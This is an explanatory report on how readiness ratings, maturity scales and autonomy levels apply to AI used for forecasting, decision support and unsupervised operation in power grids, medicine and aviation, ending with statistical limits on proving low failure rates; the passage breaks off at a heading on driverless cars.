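# Readiness Levels for AI in Forecasting, Decision Support and Unsupervised Operation in High-Stakes Sectors

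## What does it mean to call an AI system ready?

A readiness rating for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a judgement about whether the evidence supports using that system for a particular job. These ratings matter most in medicine, transport, aviation and electricity supply, where a wrong output can injure people or cut off a service they depend on. The judgement is difficult because the same software can predict an event, advise a person how to respond, or respond directly, and evidence that is good enough for prediction may be far too weak to justify letting the software act.

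In an electricity control room, for example, operators keep generation equal to demand and keep the current on every line low enough that the line doesn't overheat. AI could predict tomorrow's electricity demand for them. It could detect that a line is heading for an overload and suggest ways to relieve it, such as reconnecting circuits at a substation so that power takes another route, and leave an operator to choose. Or it could operate the switches itself.

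### Functions and ratings

These jobs are examples of three functions. Forecasting means estimating an unknown or future quantity, such as the chance that a patient has an infection now, without choosing or carrying out an action. Decision support means recommending or ranking actions for a person who decides. Unsupervised operation means choosing and carrying out actions with no person approving or watching each one.

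All three have counterparts on real grids. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning tools that forecast the charge held in the grid's batteries and the power drawn by large flexible consumers. Both produce a new forecast every hour, covering the next two hours in five-minute steps and up to a week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the results of several models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. The document describes advice to operators during emergencies only as a possible later use.

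A tool called GridOptions already gives advice of that general kind. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe it as one of the first AI decision-support tools in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It looks for congested lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operators decide what to do and carry it out.

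A good example of the third function is NAZA, a controller at France's transmission operator, RTE. It covers an area of about ten substations and works in a closed loop, using measurements from the network to take corrective actions on a timescale of seconds (Parisot, 2025, *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*). It can cut the output of renewable plants, and *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026) reports that this lets local grids take on more wind and solar power with less new construction. Because NAZA uses model predictive control, which repeatedly solves a mathematical model of the network to find the best next actions, it provides no evidence about software that learns from data.

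The ratings reflect the strength of the evidence for using a system. A system is ready if the evidence supports routine use in the stated function and conditions, moderately ready if the evidence supports use only with named restrictions or safeguards, and not ready if the evidence does not support use outside trials. These are working definitions with no official standing. The best-known established scale, the nine-step technology readiness level, measures technical maturity, which is narrower than readiness as defined here.

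An AI system's function is separate from its readiness rating. Any system, whether it does forecasting, decision support or unsupervised operation, can be rated ready, moderately ready or not ready. "Moderately ready" does not mean that a human works alongside the system. A demand forecasting model trained on mild winters may not be ready for a hard freeze, even though it controls no equipment. A tool that ranks repair jobs for a maintenance crew may be ready without qualification. A controller that does one narrow task in one zone, with a long operating record and a tested way of shutting down safely, could be ready to run unsupervised.

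Suppose the evidence supports letting a controller switch lines by itself, but only on one part of the network and only in calm weather. With those restrictions, the controller is "moderately ready" for unsupervised operation. If an operator must instead approve every switching action, the controller is doing decision support, and may well be ready for that.

### The stages of a task

Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, offers a way to tell the functions apart without relying on what a vendor calls the product. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which parts of a task to automate and how far. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate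 each stage to a different degree.

In the control room, sensors and telemetry first acquire the information. The second stage, analysis, uses the readings to estimate the flow on each line, now or tomorrow. The third, selection, picks a remedy for an overload, and the fourth opens or closes the switch. Forecasting covers only the first two stages. Decision support extends into the third, where the machine proposes a remedy for a person to decide on. Unsupervised operation covers all four.

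The stages classify what a machine does and are less useful for predicting what people will do around it. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves observed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique of such models by the researcher David Kaber, went further and agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. This is a good reason not to infer from a system's stage how safely a team will use it. The stages can still be used to sort functions, because that only requires seeing who selects the action and who carries it out.

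A system can move from one category to another even if its model doesn't change. Suppose a model estimates, every five minutes, the probability that a particular power line will overload within the hour. An operator reads the number and decides what to do, so the model is forecasting. An engineer then adds a rule that cuts the output of the nearest wind farm when the probability reaches 80 per cent. The model is just as accurate as before, but the combined system now selects an action, using a threshold the engineer set in advance, and carries it out with nobody approving or watching. This is unsupervised operation, so the rating the system earned as a forecast no longer covers it.

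The old rating leaves out the consequences of acting on a forecast. Suppose the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Then on one in five of the occasions when the model gives exactly 80 per cent, no overload would have occurred. An operator with other information might recognise some of those occasions, but the trigger cuts the wind farm on all of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on costs. If a cut costs C and always prevents an overload that would cost L, acting at probability p is worthwhile when p × L exceeds C, that is, when p exceeds C/L. If an overload costs twenty times as much as a cut, the threshold is 5 per cent, and nineteen out of twenty cuts made at exactly that threshold will be needless. Measures of forecast accuracy do not include C or L. They also leave out the cut's effect on the rest of the network,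 which must supply replacement power, perhaps over another line close to its own limit.

Newer software blurs the boundary further, because one product can cross it within a single task. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift in power-system research from models that supply an analysis to AI agents, which are general-purpose models that plan and act through software tools over many steps. Such an agent might retrieve grid data, run a forecast, call a solver to find a remedy and, if it has access, send the command. Which function to rate depends on the product's permissions and how it is connected to other systems, not on whether it is called an agent.

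### Approval, monitoring and absence

An AI system can act while a person watches and has the power to intervene. This arrangement falls between having a person approve each action and having no person involved. A paper on aviation automation from MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises a scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995) that separates these cases well. On that scale, a system may suggest actions while the human decides and acts, decide and act once the human agrees, decide and act unless the human vetoes it, or, at the far end, operate with the human doing nothing.

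Approval and monitoring differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. If the operator is called away from the desk, nothing goes ahead under an approval rule, but everything goes ahead under a monitoring rule. The table compares these arrangements with the four stages.

| Stage | Forecasting | Decision support | Monitored operation | Unsupervised operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | AI | AI | AI | AI |
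| Analyse it | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Select an action | Person | AI proposes, person decides | AI | AI |
| Carry it out | Person | Person, or AI after approval | AI, unless a person stops it | AI |

Monitored operation is a stopping place on the way to unsupervised operation, and a good record there does not transfer automatically. Part of the record belongs to the people who stepped in. Nor does a screen in the room prove that anyone is monitoring. NAZA has a display for control-room staff, but it acts within seconds, and a person who can only read about an action afterwards is not supervising it. The classification should follow what people can do in the time available. (How well people perform as monitors even when they do have time is a separate problem, and a serious one.)

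Engineers who design for critical infrastructure tend to keep a person involved even at the highest level of automation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI-based control. Under full AI-based control, operators still combine simple autonomous routines, and the design must let the system return to lower levels of automation when something breaks. This is a fallback, meaning whatever takes over, or the safe state the system enters, when the AI fails or meets conditions it was not approved for. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also hold that no single division of labour suits every application, and that designers have to reconsider it for each domain and operating scenario.

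### Capability, autonomy and preparedness

Capability is what an AI system can do at its best, but calling the system ready requires evidence of what it will do in use, which can be very different. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that medical AI with superhuman benchmark scores brings little or no benefit if it never enters clinical practice, and that researchers often choose benchmarks because the data are available and scoring is easy. They also describe how developers commonly assume that a model has a laboratory value as soon as staff take the sample, although in a hospital the value arrives only with the laboratory's report. Such a model can do very well on old records but cannot run in real time at a bedside, because it relies on results that are not yet available.

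NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, looked into software that searches for better ways to configure the connections in a power grid, for example to relieve an overloaded line. It found such tools partially developed and operational at 13 transmission operators, with evidence of savings of up to $100 million, but still judged the technology to be at an early stage. The tools remained confined to test environments or limited control-room support, NESO reported, and only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning in them. The savings show that the tools can be valuable, but not how often they would go wrong if nobody checked them.

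Autonomy is how much of a task a system is permitted to do without a person. It doesn't indicate how well the system does the task. The protective devices at a substation disconnect equipment within milliseconds of a fault, without human approval, yet they can do almost nothing else. A far more capable language model might be permitted only to draft a shift report. Changing a system's access rights can raise its autonomy in an afternoon, but its readiness for the new function still depends on the existing evidence.

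An organisation's preparedness is different again, since it describes the buyer. ERCOT reports that its data sit on separate enterprise systems and that much of the material is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to reach. It also says that few of its staff are prepared to build and use machine-learning tools, because it has traditionally hired for power-systems experience, and that security standards for critical infrastructure limit its use of cloud computing. Such obstacles can keep a utility from running a forecasting model that is ready, but they do not make the model worse. A well-staffed utility with clean data can still buy a model that is not ready.

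If the evidence for a system comes from sites with trained staff and complete data, its readiness rating holds only under those conditions. An organisation without them is using the system outside its rating.

### What exactly receives the rating

A readiness rating applies to a system performing a specific function under specific operating conditions. The system includes the model, its data feeds, its interface and its fallback. The operating conditions are the places, inputs, times and situations for which the system is approved.

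"AI in health care" is too broad a category for any readiness rating to be right. Sokol and colleagues contrast the successes of AI in medical imaging, such as detecting diabetic eye disease, with its limited effect on sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself in response to an infection. Reading an image is often a self-contained task, whereas sepsis unfolds over time and doctors still disagree about how to recognise it. Even "AI for sepsis" is too broad, because many findings about adults do not carry over to children, who fall into six clinically and physiologically distinct groups. Excellent evidence for a model in adult intensive care therefore does not support any rating for its use with newborns.

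The product category is just as poor a guide to the function. Sokol and colleagues call "decision support" a misnomer for much medical software, because it gives doctors a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgement. GridOptions, by contrast, gives operators evidence for and against a range of options. Both are decision support under this report's definition, because a person makes the decision, but evidence that one design helps people decide well would not show that the other does.

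A proper readiness claim about GridOptions would have to specify the version, the part of the network and the kinds of action it covers. The first version recommends remedies for congestion up to 24 hours ahead, and operators carry out every action themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues still want its uncertainty, robustness and reliability quantified, and they would explore more advanced modes only after the present version has proved successful. Its use in a working control room supports a rating of "moderately ready" at most for recommending remedies to operators, and does not support letting the tool operate switches itself.

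## Which scales rate readiness and autonomy, and what do they measure?

Engineers, regulators and policy analysts already use several numbered scales for AI. Most measure either technical maturity or autonomy, so they can't provide a readiness rating on their own. A newer group of frameworks scores a system, or the organisation receiving it, on several criteria, and users have to decide how to combine good and bad scores.

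### The nine technology readiness levels

NASA devised technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1970s to compare technologies it might put on a spacecraft. It later extended the original seven levels to nine, and other US agencies adopted the scale. According to *Technology Readiness Levels*, a guide from the US Congress's audit agency (GAO), experts agree that TRLs are the most common systematic way to communicate whether a technology is ready to go into a product.

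Suppose a team wants to predict overloads on a power line. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle that wind and temperature change how much current a line can safely carry. At level 2 they propose an application, and at level 3 an experiment shows that the central idea works. The parts work together in a laboratory at level 4 and in realistic conditions, such as a replay of data from a real network, at level 5. A prototype of the whole system works in realistic conditions at level 6 and in a live control room at level 7. By level 8 the team has finished the product and qualified it through testing, and at level 9 it has operated successfully in service.

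Each step is a demonstration in more demanding surroundings. This helps a buyer, who can tell from "level 4" that nobody has shown the system working outside a laboratory. The scale does not measure error rates. A level 9 system has operated successfully, but its rating does not record how often it failed along the way or what happened when it did.

The omission is more serious for software that learns from data. Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a model could reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They argue that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, so a few demonstrations reveal a good deal about them. A learned model may recognise targets very well in clear weather but fail in fog, which a field demonstration on a clear day would not reveal.

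This can happen even when the demonstration was honest and the model passed it comfortably. Suppose a vision model is right 99 per cent of the time in clear air and 50 per cent of the time in fog. If 5 per cent of the trial images contain fog, it scores about 97 per cent. If a unit then uses the same model on a coast where 60 per cent of the images contain fog, it scores about 70 per cent, even though its accuracy in each kind of weather hasn't changed.

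A strict assessor could argue that level 9 means success in the intended environment, so a system should drop down the scale when it moves to a new one. This works for a rocket valve because the engineers know when they have moved it to a different rocket. But a learned system's environment includes its data, which can change even if nothing else does. If a hospital replaces its blood analysers, or starts admitting patients from a neighbouring hospital that has closed, the inputs to its sepsis model change but the model doesn't, and nobody may think to check whether the old level still applies.

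### Readiness levels for machine learning

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to machine learning. Its Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) run from 0 to 9. Each level ends in a review, and the panel grows as the project advances. Level 0 consists of ideas and mathematics, and only the head of the laboratory reviews it. Fellow researchers review the first experiments at level 1. Engineers join at level 3, when the team turns research code into something other people can maintain. Level 4 is a proof of concept on real data, and its review covers privacy, security and the limits of the method. By level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product, and it checks every requirement before the decision to deploy.

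Several of these steps deal with changing inputs. At level 6, developers check how well the model performs on data from different sources. At level 8, they run a shadow trial, in which the model receives live data but nobody acts on its outputs. After deployment, they keep logging the statistical properties of the inputs and predictions to detect when either begins to drift.

A document called a TRL card accompanies the project through the levels and records its data, assumptions and known weak points. Lavin and colleagues print the card for a tool that classifies brain tissue from microscope slides. The card lists the tool at level 4, with an accuracy above 97 per cent on the five main types of brain cancer. It also includes warnings that a change of imaging source will require retraining the full model, that a human expert must take part, and that nobody has yet validated the tool for other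 diseases. These warnings come close to a statement of operating conditions and would help a hospital far more than the level would.

Deliberate returns to an earlier level, called "switchbacks", are also a normal part of MLTRL. A switchback lowers the official rating, so a component that drops from level 5 to level 3 has to meet the requirements and pass the reviews again. This is stricter than just retraining a model on newer data and continuing. Any change to a component in a deployed product sends the work back to level 7 or lower. Level 7 is where engineers integrate the model with other systems.

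One project that followed the framework used a camera network to find meteors. Its team moved a promising training method back from level 8 to level 7 so that the rest of the project could continue without it. The project also shows why monitoring has to continue at level 9, because fireflies and other insects were misidentified as meteors at stations in Australia and New Zealand.

Under MLTRL, a system's level is that of its lowest part, so a level 9 forecasting model with a level 4 data pipeline makes a level 4 system. Lavin and Renard (2020) introduced this rule in the first version of the framework, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*. They also prohibited skipping levels once a project has entered the process, although a team that begins with an off-the-shelf image recogniser can enter at level 4. They wanted each requirement to have a risk figure, equal to the probability of failure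 multiplied by the component's value on a scale from 1 to 10. A component with a 2 per cent chance of failure and a value of 10 gets 0.2, and so does one with a 10 per cent chance and a value of 2. These figures help a team decide what to test but don't affect the system's level, so two systems at level 9 may carry very different risks.

MLTRL measures how carefully a team has developed and checked its software. It covers much more of what goes wrong with learned systems than NASA's scale does, but it sets no minimum accuracy for every model. Each project team writes its own requirements, and a panel can pass a system that meets weak ones. The evidence that the process leads to better products is also thin. Lavin and colleagues call the process proven and describe several projects that used it, including some of their own, but they don't compare these with similar projects that didn't use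 it.

The level also does not record the system's function. At level 6, developers may find that they can deploy a model only as an adviser inside a system of fixed rules. The level is the same with or without this restriction, even though the restriction is very important to anyone deciding how far to trust the product.

### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy scales record a system's function, at least roughly. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI into three levels. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five, which its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 describes as notional.

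The table puts these next to the two maturity scales. Levels in the same row share a number and nothing else.

| Level | TRL | MLTRL | SAE J3016 (driving) | EASA (aviation) | NRC (nuclear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | First principles | No driving automation | – | No AI |
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Goal-oriented research | Driver assistance: steering or speed | Assistance to a person | Insight: machine assists a human decision |
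| 2 | Application proposed | Proof of principle | Partial: steering and speed, driver watches | Human–AI teaming | Collaboration: machine recommends, person vets and acts |
| 3 | Central idea shown by experiment | System development | Conditional: system drives, person takes over on request | Advanced automation | Operation: machine decides and acts, person oversees |
| 4 | Parts work in a laboratory | Proof of concept on real data | High: system drives and provides its own fallback, in limited conditions | – | Fully autonomous |
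| 5 | Parts work in realistic conditions | Machine-learning capability | Full: as level 4, wherever a person could drive | – | – |
| 6 | Prototype works in realistic conditions | Application development | – | – | – |
| 7 | Prototype works in real operations | Integration | – | – | – |
| 8 | Finished system qualified by testing | Flight-ready | – | – | – |
| 9 | System proven in service | Deployment | – | – | – |

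Depending on the scale, a claim that an AI product has "reached level 4" could mean that its parts work in a laboratory, that it has had a first trial on real data, that it can drive a car around part of a city without a human driver, or that it could run a reactor without an operator.

The SAE levels depend on who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong. At levels 1 and 2 the driver has to watch the road throughout, so both count as monitored operation. At level 3 the driver can look away but must take over when the system requests it. The standard has no separate level for systems that only give advice. A collision warning is level 0, however good the AI, because the person still does the driving.

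EASA's level 1 ranges from presenting information better to helping a person choose an action, including by advising them. At level 2, a person and an AI system share the work. At level 3, a person can override the system's decisions in one subdivision but nobody can in the other, so readers can't tell from "level 3" alone whether anyone could intervene.

The NRC scale combines how much the machine does and how much is at stake in a single rating. A person makes the decision at both levels 1 and 2, but level 1 uses would not affect a plant's safety, security or control, while level 2 recommendations could.

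The NRC also separates automation from autonomy. A protection system that acts when a reactor reading passes a fixed limit is automation, because engineers wrote the rule. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. The wind farm trigger described earlier falls between the two, because it combines a learned model with a fixed rule. The NRC published a newer strategic plan in September 2025, and the older levels are best treated as a way of sorting proposals.

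None of these autonomy levels certifies performance. A J3016 level is based on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not on test results. If two robotaxi services operate at level 4 in the same city and one crashes ten times as often as the other, both are still level 4. A spotless record would not raise either to level 5, which depends on where the vehicle can drive. The NRC notes that higher autonomy may require greater regulatory scrutiny, so a high level on its scale indicates how closely a regulator should examine a system, not whether one has done so. EASA uses its levels to decide which guidance applies to a proposal, and approval is a separate step. A high level on TRL or MLTRL does mean that somebody has run tests, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

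A single autonomy level also describes a system poorly if people oversee it in different ways at different times. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure. The AI may act alone, act under a supervisor who can interrupt it, wait for approval, or work within goals and limits that people set. They recommend the last mode for crises. They would let the AI act alone to balance a grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow, but require approval to restore service after a failure, because a mistake could do major harm. One installation may need to switch between modes or run several at once, so even a fully mature grid controller might need permission to reconnect a city. Their proposal draws on published research, standards and law, and still needs operational testing.

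### Judging several things at once

Since one number leaves out so much, some researchers prefer to assess several qualities separately. Browne and Bailey propose five for military AI that does a narrow task, such as recognising targets or predicting when equipment will fail:

- Alignment: the system's behaviour stays within its commanders' intentions, the law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: tests across many conditions, including attempts to make the system fail, give good reason to rely on it.
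- Governance: somebody is accountable for the system, monitors it and can shut it off.
- Data readiness: the training and test data represent the conditions of use.
- Human readiness: operators have the training to know when to rely on the system and when to step in.

These measures work as gates. For example, a vision model might perform well in laboratory lighting but not at dusk. A review of its training images would show that most were taken in daytime, which would lower its data readiness, and trials at dusk would lower justified confidence. The developers would then know to collect dusk images, retrain the model and test it again, which they could not have learned from a TRL of 7.

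Browne and Bailey hold that a low score on one criterion, such as alignment or confidence, should stop deployment until the developers correct it. They also accept that a force in urgent need might field a system that only partly meets a criterion, provided that the force acknowledges the shortfall and takes steps to limit the risk. This exception weakens the rule, although wartime procurement would probably work this way anyway. The passing standard is harder to set. Browne and Bailey concede that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible, so somebody has to judge how much is enough. They also concede that an organisation can satisfy governance requirements merely by completing checklists.

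A system can satisfy all of this and still stall because the institution receiving it can't use it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) studies two such projects in a large public school system. One uses photographs to estimate young children's body measurements, so that staff can identify pupils who may need a referral. The team had collected data and begun developing a model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six more months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site and work around the school calendar. The second project analyses children's speech for signs of risk in early learning. Before wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatising labels, and formal procedures for referring children for help.

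Legara and colleagues use these cases to derive five conditions for the institution. Its approval process and daily work must fit the system. The institution also needs access to representative data, qualified people to review the outputs and act on them, money to maintain the system after the pilot, and a clear legal basis. Legara and colleagues then place the institution at one of four stages for that system: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment.

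Legara and colleagues deliberately set no overall score and no cut-offs. Doubt about whether the data can legally be shared may stop a project, whereas a shortage of trained operators may only limit it to a pilot. Two cases from one school system can't establish which weaknesses predict failure, and Legara and colleagues don't claim that they do. The basic idea applies readily to other sectors. In a hospital, an accurate sepsis alert does little good if nobody on the ward is free to respond. For electric utilities, Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) likewise starts with an organisation's existing capabilities and gaps, then matches them to uses of AI.

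### Scoring 14 uses of AI on the grid

*Unlocking AI's Grid Modernization Potential* (Londagin, 2025) recommends where the US government should direct money and attention. Shane Londagin, a policy adviser at the think tank Third Way, wrote the memo, which the Federation of American Scientists first published. It takes 14 uses of AI from a Department of Energy report and gives each one six scores from 0 to 5, including scores for several kinds of readiness.

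Three of the six scores measure readiness. The technical score covers whether the tool is mature and validated and performs well. The financial score covers whether it is cost-effective and whether utilities can fund it. The regulatory score covers whether utilities can deploy it under existing rules and with institutional support. A use's readiness score is the average of these three. The other three measure impact, covering the tool's value, whether it makes other grid improvements possible, and whether AI is the right tool for the job.

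| Category | Uses | One example | Average readiness | Average impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid planning | 4 | Faster studies of new grid connections | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Siting and permitting | 3 | Analysis of local zoning rules | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Operations and reliability | 3 | Short-term demand forecasts | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Resilience | 4 | Detection of faults and cyber intrusions | 3.4 | 4.2 |

By these scores, nearly half of the 14 uses have high impact and are ready to deploy now. About 40 per cent have high potential impact but need more research and investment, and two score low on both scales. Detection of unusual events on the grid, which is already in use, scores highest overall. Planning scores lowest for readiness, at 2.3, but that isn't a rating of the software alone. Londagin considers many planning tools technically mature and attributes much of the difficulty to financial and regulatory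 hurdles.

Londagin assigned the scores from published literature, industry examples and professional experience, consulted outside experts, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to help refine the 0-to-5 scale. The technical scores build on TRLs and so have the same weaknesses. These methods are acceptable for a policy memo, but the scores are one informed person's judgement, and small differences between them mean little. Resilience has four uses with three readiness scores each. If those twelve scores are whole numbers, raising any two by one point would lift the category from 3.4 to 3.6, level with operations.

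A bigger problem for anyone who wants a readiness rating is that the categories combine different functions. Resilience includes detecting anomalies, which is forecasting in the broad sense used here, helping operators respond to storms, which is decision support, and "self-healing" networks that isolate faults and reroute power autonomously. A utility can't use an average of 3.4 across all of these to decide whether to let software operate its switches. None of the six questions directly addresses the harm a wrong output could do.

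### Average or lowest score

Averaging can also hide a low score that prevents a tool from being used. A hypothetical grid tool scores 5 for technical readiness, 5 for financial readiness and 1 for regulatory readiness, because current rules forbid its use. Its average is about 3.7, which is higher than the average for grid operations, a category that Londagin describes as "ready-now". A second tool with scores of 4, 4 and 3 has the same average, even though a utility could probably start using that one.

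Averaging the scores lets an extra point for cost-effectiveness make up for a point lost on legality. When a system needs to be satisfactory on every criterion, it makes more sense to take the lowest score, which is 1 for the first tool and 3 for the second. Lavin and colleagues apply this rule to the parts of a system. In one of their examples, a recycling app chains several models together, and a slight decline in the first may have no visible effect for a long time. Then someone photographs an unusual object and the whole app fails, even if its other parts have good scores.

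Using the lowest score as the overall result has drawbacks too. It discards information, since a tool with scores of 5, 5 and 1 gets the same result as one with 1, 1 and 1, although the first needs to improve on only one criterion and the second on all three. It is also sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose a tool deserves 4 on every criterion, but each score is equally likely to come out as 3, 4 or 5, independently of the others. The average will be right in the long run, but the lowest of three scores will be 3 about 70 per cent of the time, and the lowest of six about 91 per cent of the time. Assessing a tool on more criteria therefore tends to lower its result, even if the tool is no worse.

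Averages are therefore more defensible for Londagin's purpose of comparing many technologies to decide where public money would do the most good. A funding agency may even prefer the tool with scores of 5, 5 and 1, because changing one rule could allow a mature and affordable product to be used. A control room deciding whether to switch on a tool tomorrow has much more reason to look at the lowest score, at least among the criteria for safety or legality.

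Even then, the control room needs to know which criterion produced the 1. A grant would solve the problem if the 1 is financial, meaning the utility can't afford a sound tool, but if the 1 is technical, it would pay for a tool that doesn't work.

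## How much evidence does a rating need?

How much evidence a rating needs depends mostly on how rare dangerous failures have to be. A few hundred trials can show that a system fails less than once in a hundred uses, but no practical amount of testing can show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. A claim like that has to rest partly on how the system is built and what protects people when it fails.

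### What each kind of evidence can miss

Developers usually start with cheap, artificial tests and move towards slow, realistic ones. The table follows a hospital model that warns staff about sepsis.

| Evidence | What happens | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model answers a fixed set of cases with known answers | The cases differ from the hospital's own patients |
| Test on past data | The model runs on the hospital's old records | The records include laboratory results that would have arrived too late |
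| Simulation | The system runs on an artificial ward, including rare emergencies | Real patients and staff behave differently |
| Shadow trial | The model receives live data, but nobody acts on its warnings | Staff ignore good warnings or follow bad ones |
| Controlled trial | Some wards use the model, others don't, and researchers compare the patients | A harm is too rare to appear among the patients enrolled |
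| Limited deployment | A few wards use the model routinely, with extra checks | Alerts from the whole hospital would overwhelm the specialists who respond |
| Operating record | The hospital logs results for months or years | Nobody notices some failures, and some conditions have yet to occur |

Benchmarks test only the model, but a rating covers the whole system. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding when to authorise AI systems, Srivastava (2026) points out that a model with excellent scores may be part of a system whose reviewers treat the approval step as a formality.

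Earlier kinds of evidence are still needed once later kinds are available. Ten years of operation without a severe storm reveal less about how a system handles one than a week of good simulation does. An operating record also has no comparison group, so if deaths fall after a hospital installs the model, the cause could be a new team of nurses. If a warning prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record can list that success as a false alarm.

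A shadow trial can provide much of the evidence needed to rate a forecasting system, because researchers can compare its forecasts with what happened. Decision support needs more evidence because its value depends on what people do with the advice, so researchers also have to compare decisions made with and without it. For unsupervised operation, a shadow trial leaves out the most important evidence, which is what happens after the software acts. If the software would have opened a switch but nobody let it, researchers can't tell from the log how the network would have responded.

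### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long clean run would be very surprising. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians often look for the p that would produce one only 5 per cent of the time:

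(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) uses a bound of the same form for robots and vehicles.

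The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but it may also be above it, because a system that fails too often will occasionally perform well in testing by chance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI, argues that regulators and legal frameworks must explicitly allow for this remaining chance.

To support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a system needs about 30,000 decisions without a failure. If it fails once, it needs about 47,000 decisions in total. A grid tool that makes a decision every five minutes reaches 30,000 in 104 days, but one that produces a single plan each day needs 82 years. Replaying stored cases is much quicker, if somebody can tell whether each answer was right. Smaller tests support weaker claims. An AI agent that completes all 300 tasks in a benchmark has shown only that its failure rate is below about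 1 in 100.

The number of trials needed also depends heavily on the statistical method. *Bounding the Black Box* uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that does not take advantage of failures being rare. In its standard form, it requires about 150 million trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which is 5,000 times as many as the rule of three requires. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that bounds of this kind could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

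### Failure rates too low to test

Some equipment has to meet a much stricter standard. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on one machine. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

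Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the obvious ways around this problem, including testing many copies at once. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

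Another approach is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

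Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Two AI models trained on overlapping data could easily have the same problem.

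Testing may not reveal the shared failures either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, a shared failure would happen about once in 10 billion hours. If shared failures instead happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not produce one, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent.

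Littlewood and Strigini get a similar result by asking how a failure-free test should change an observer's beliefs. If the observer starts with no information about the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify even odds on another thousand. To have even odds on a million hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe before the test that the software will run that long. Most of the confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design or the record of very similar products.

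Testing is still useful at moderate failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in every case. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, which is about the lowest rate that 30,000 tests without a failure can support.

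### How far a driverless car must drive

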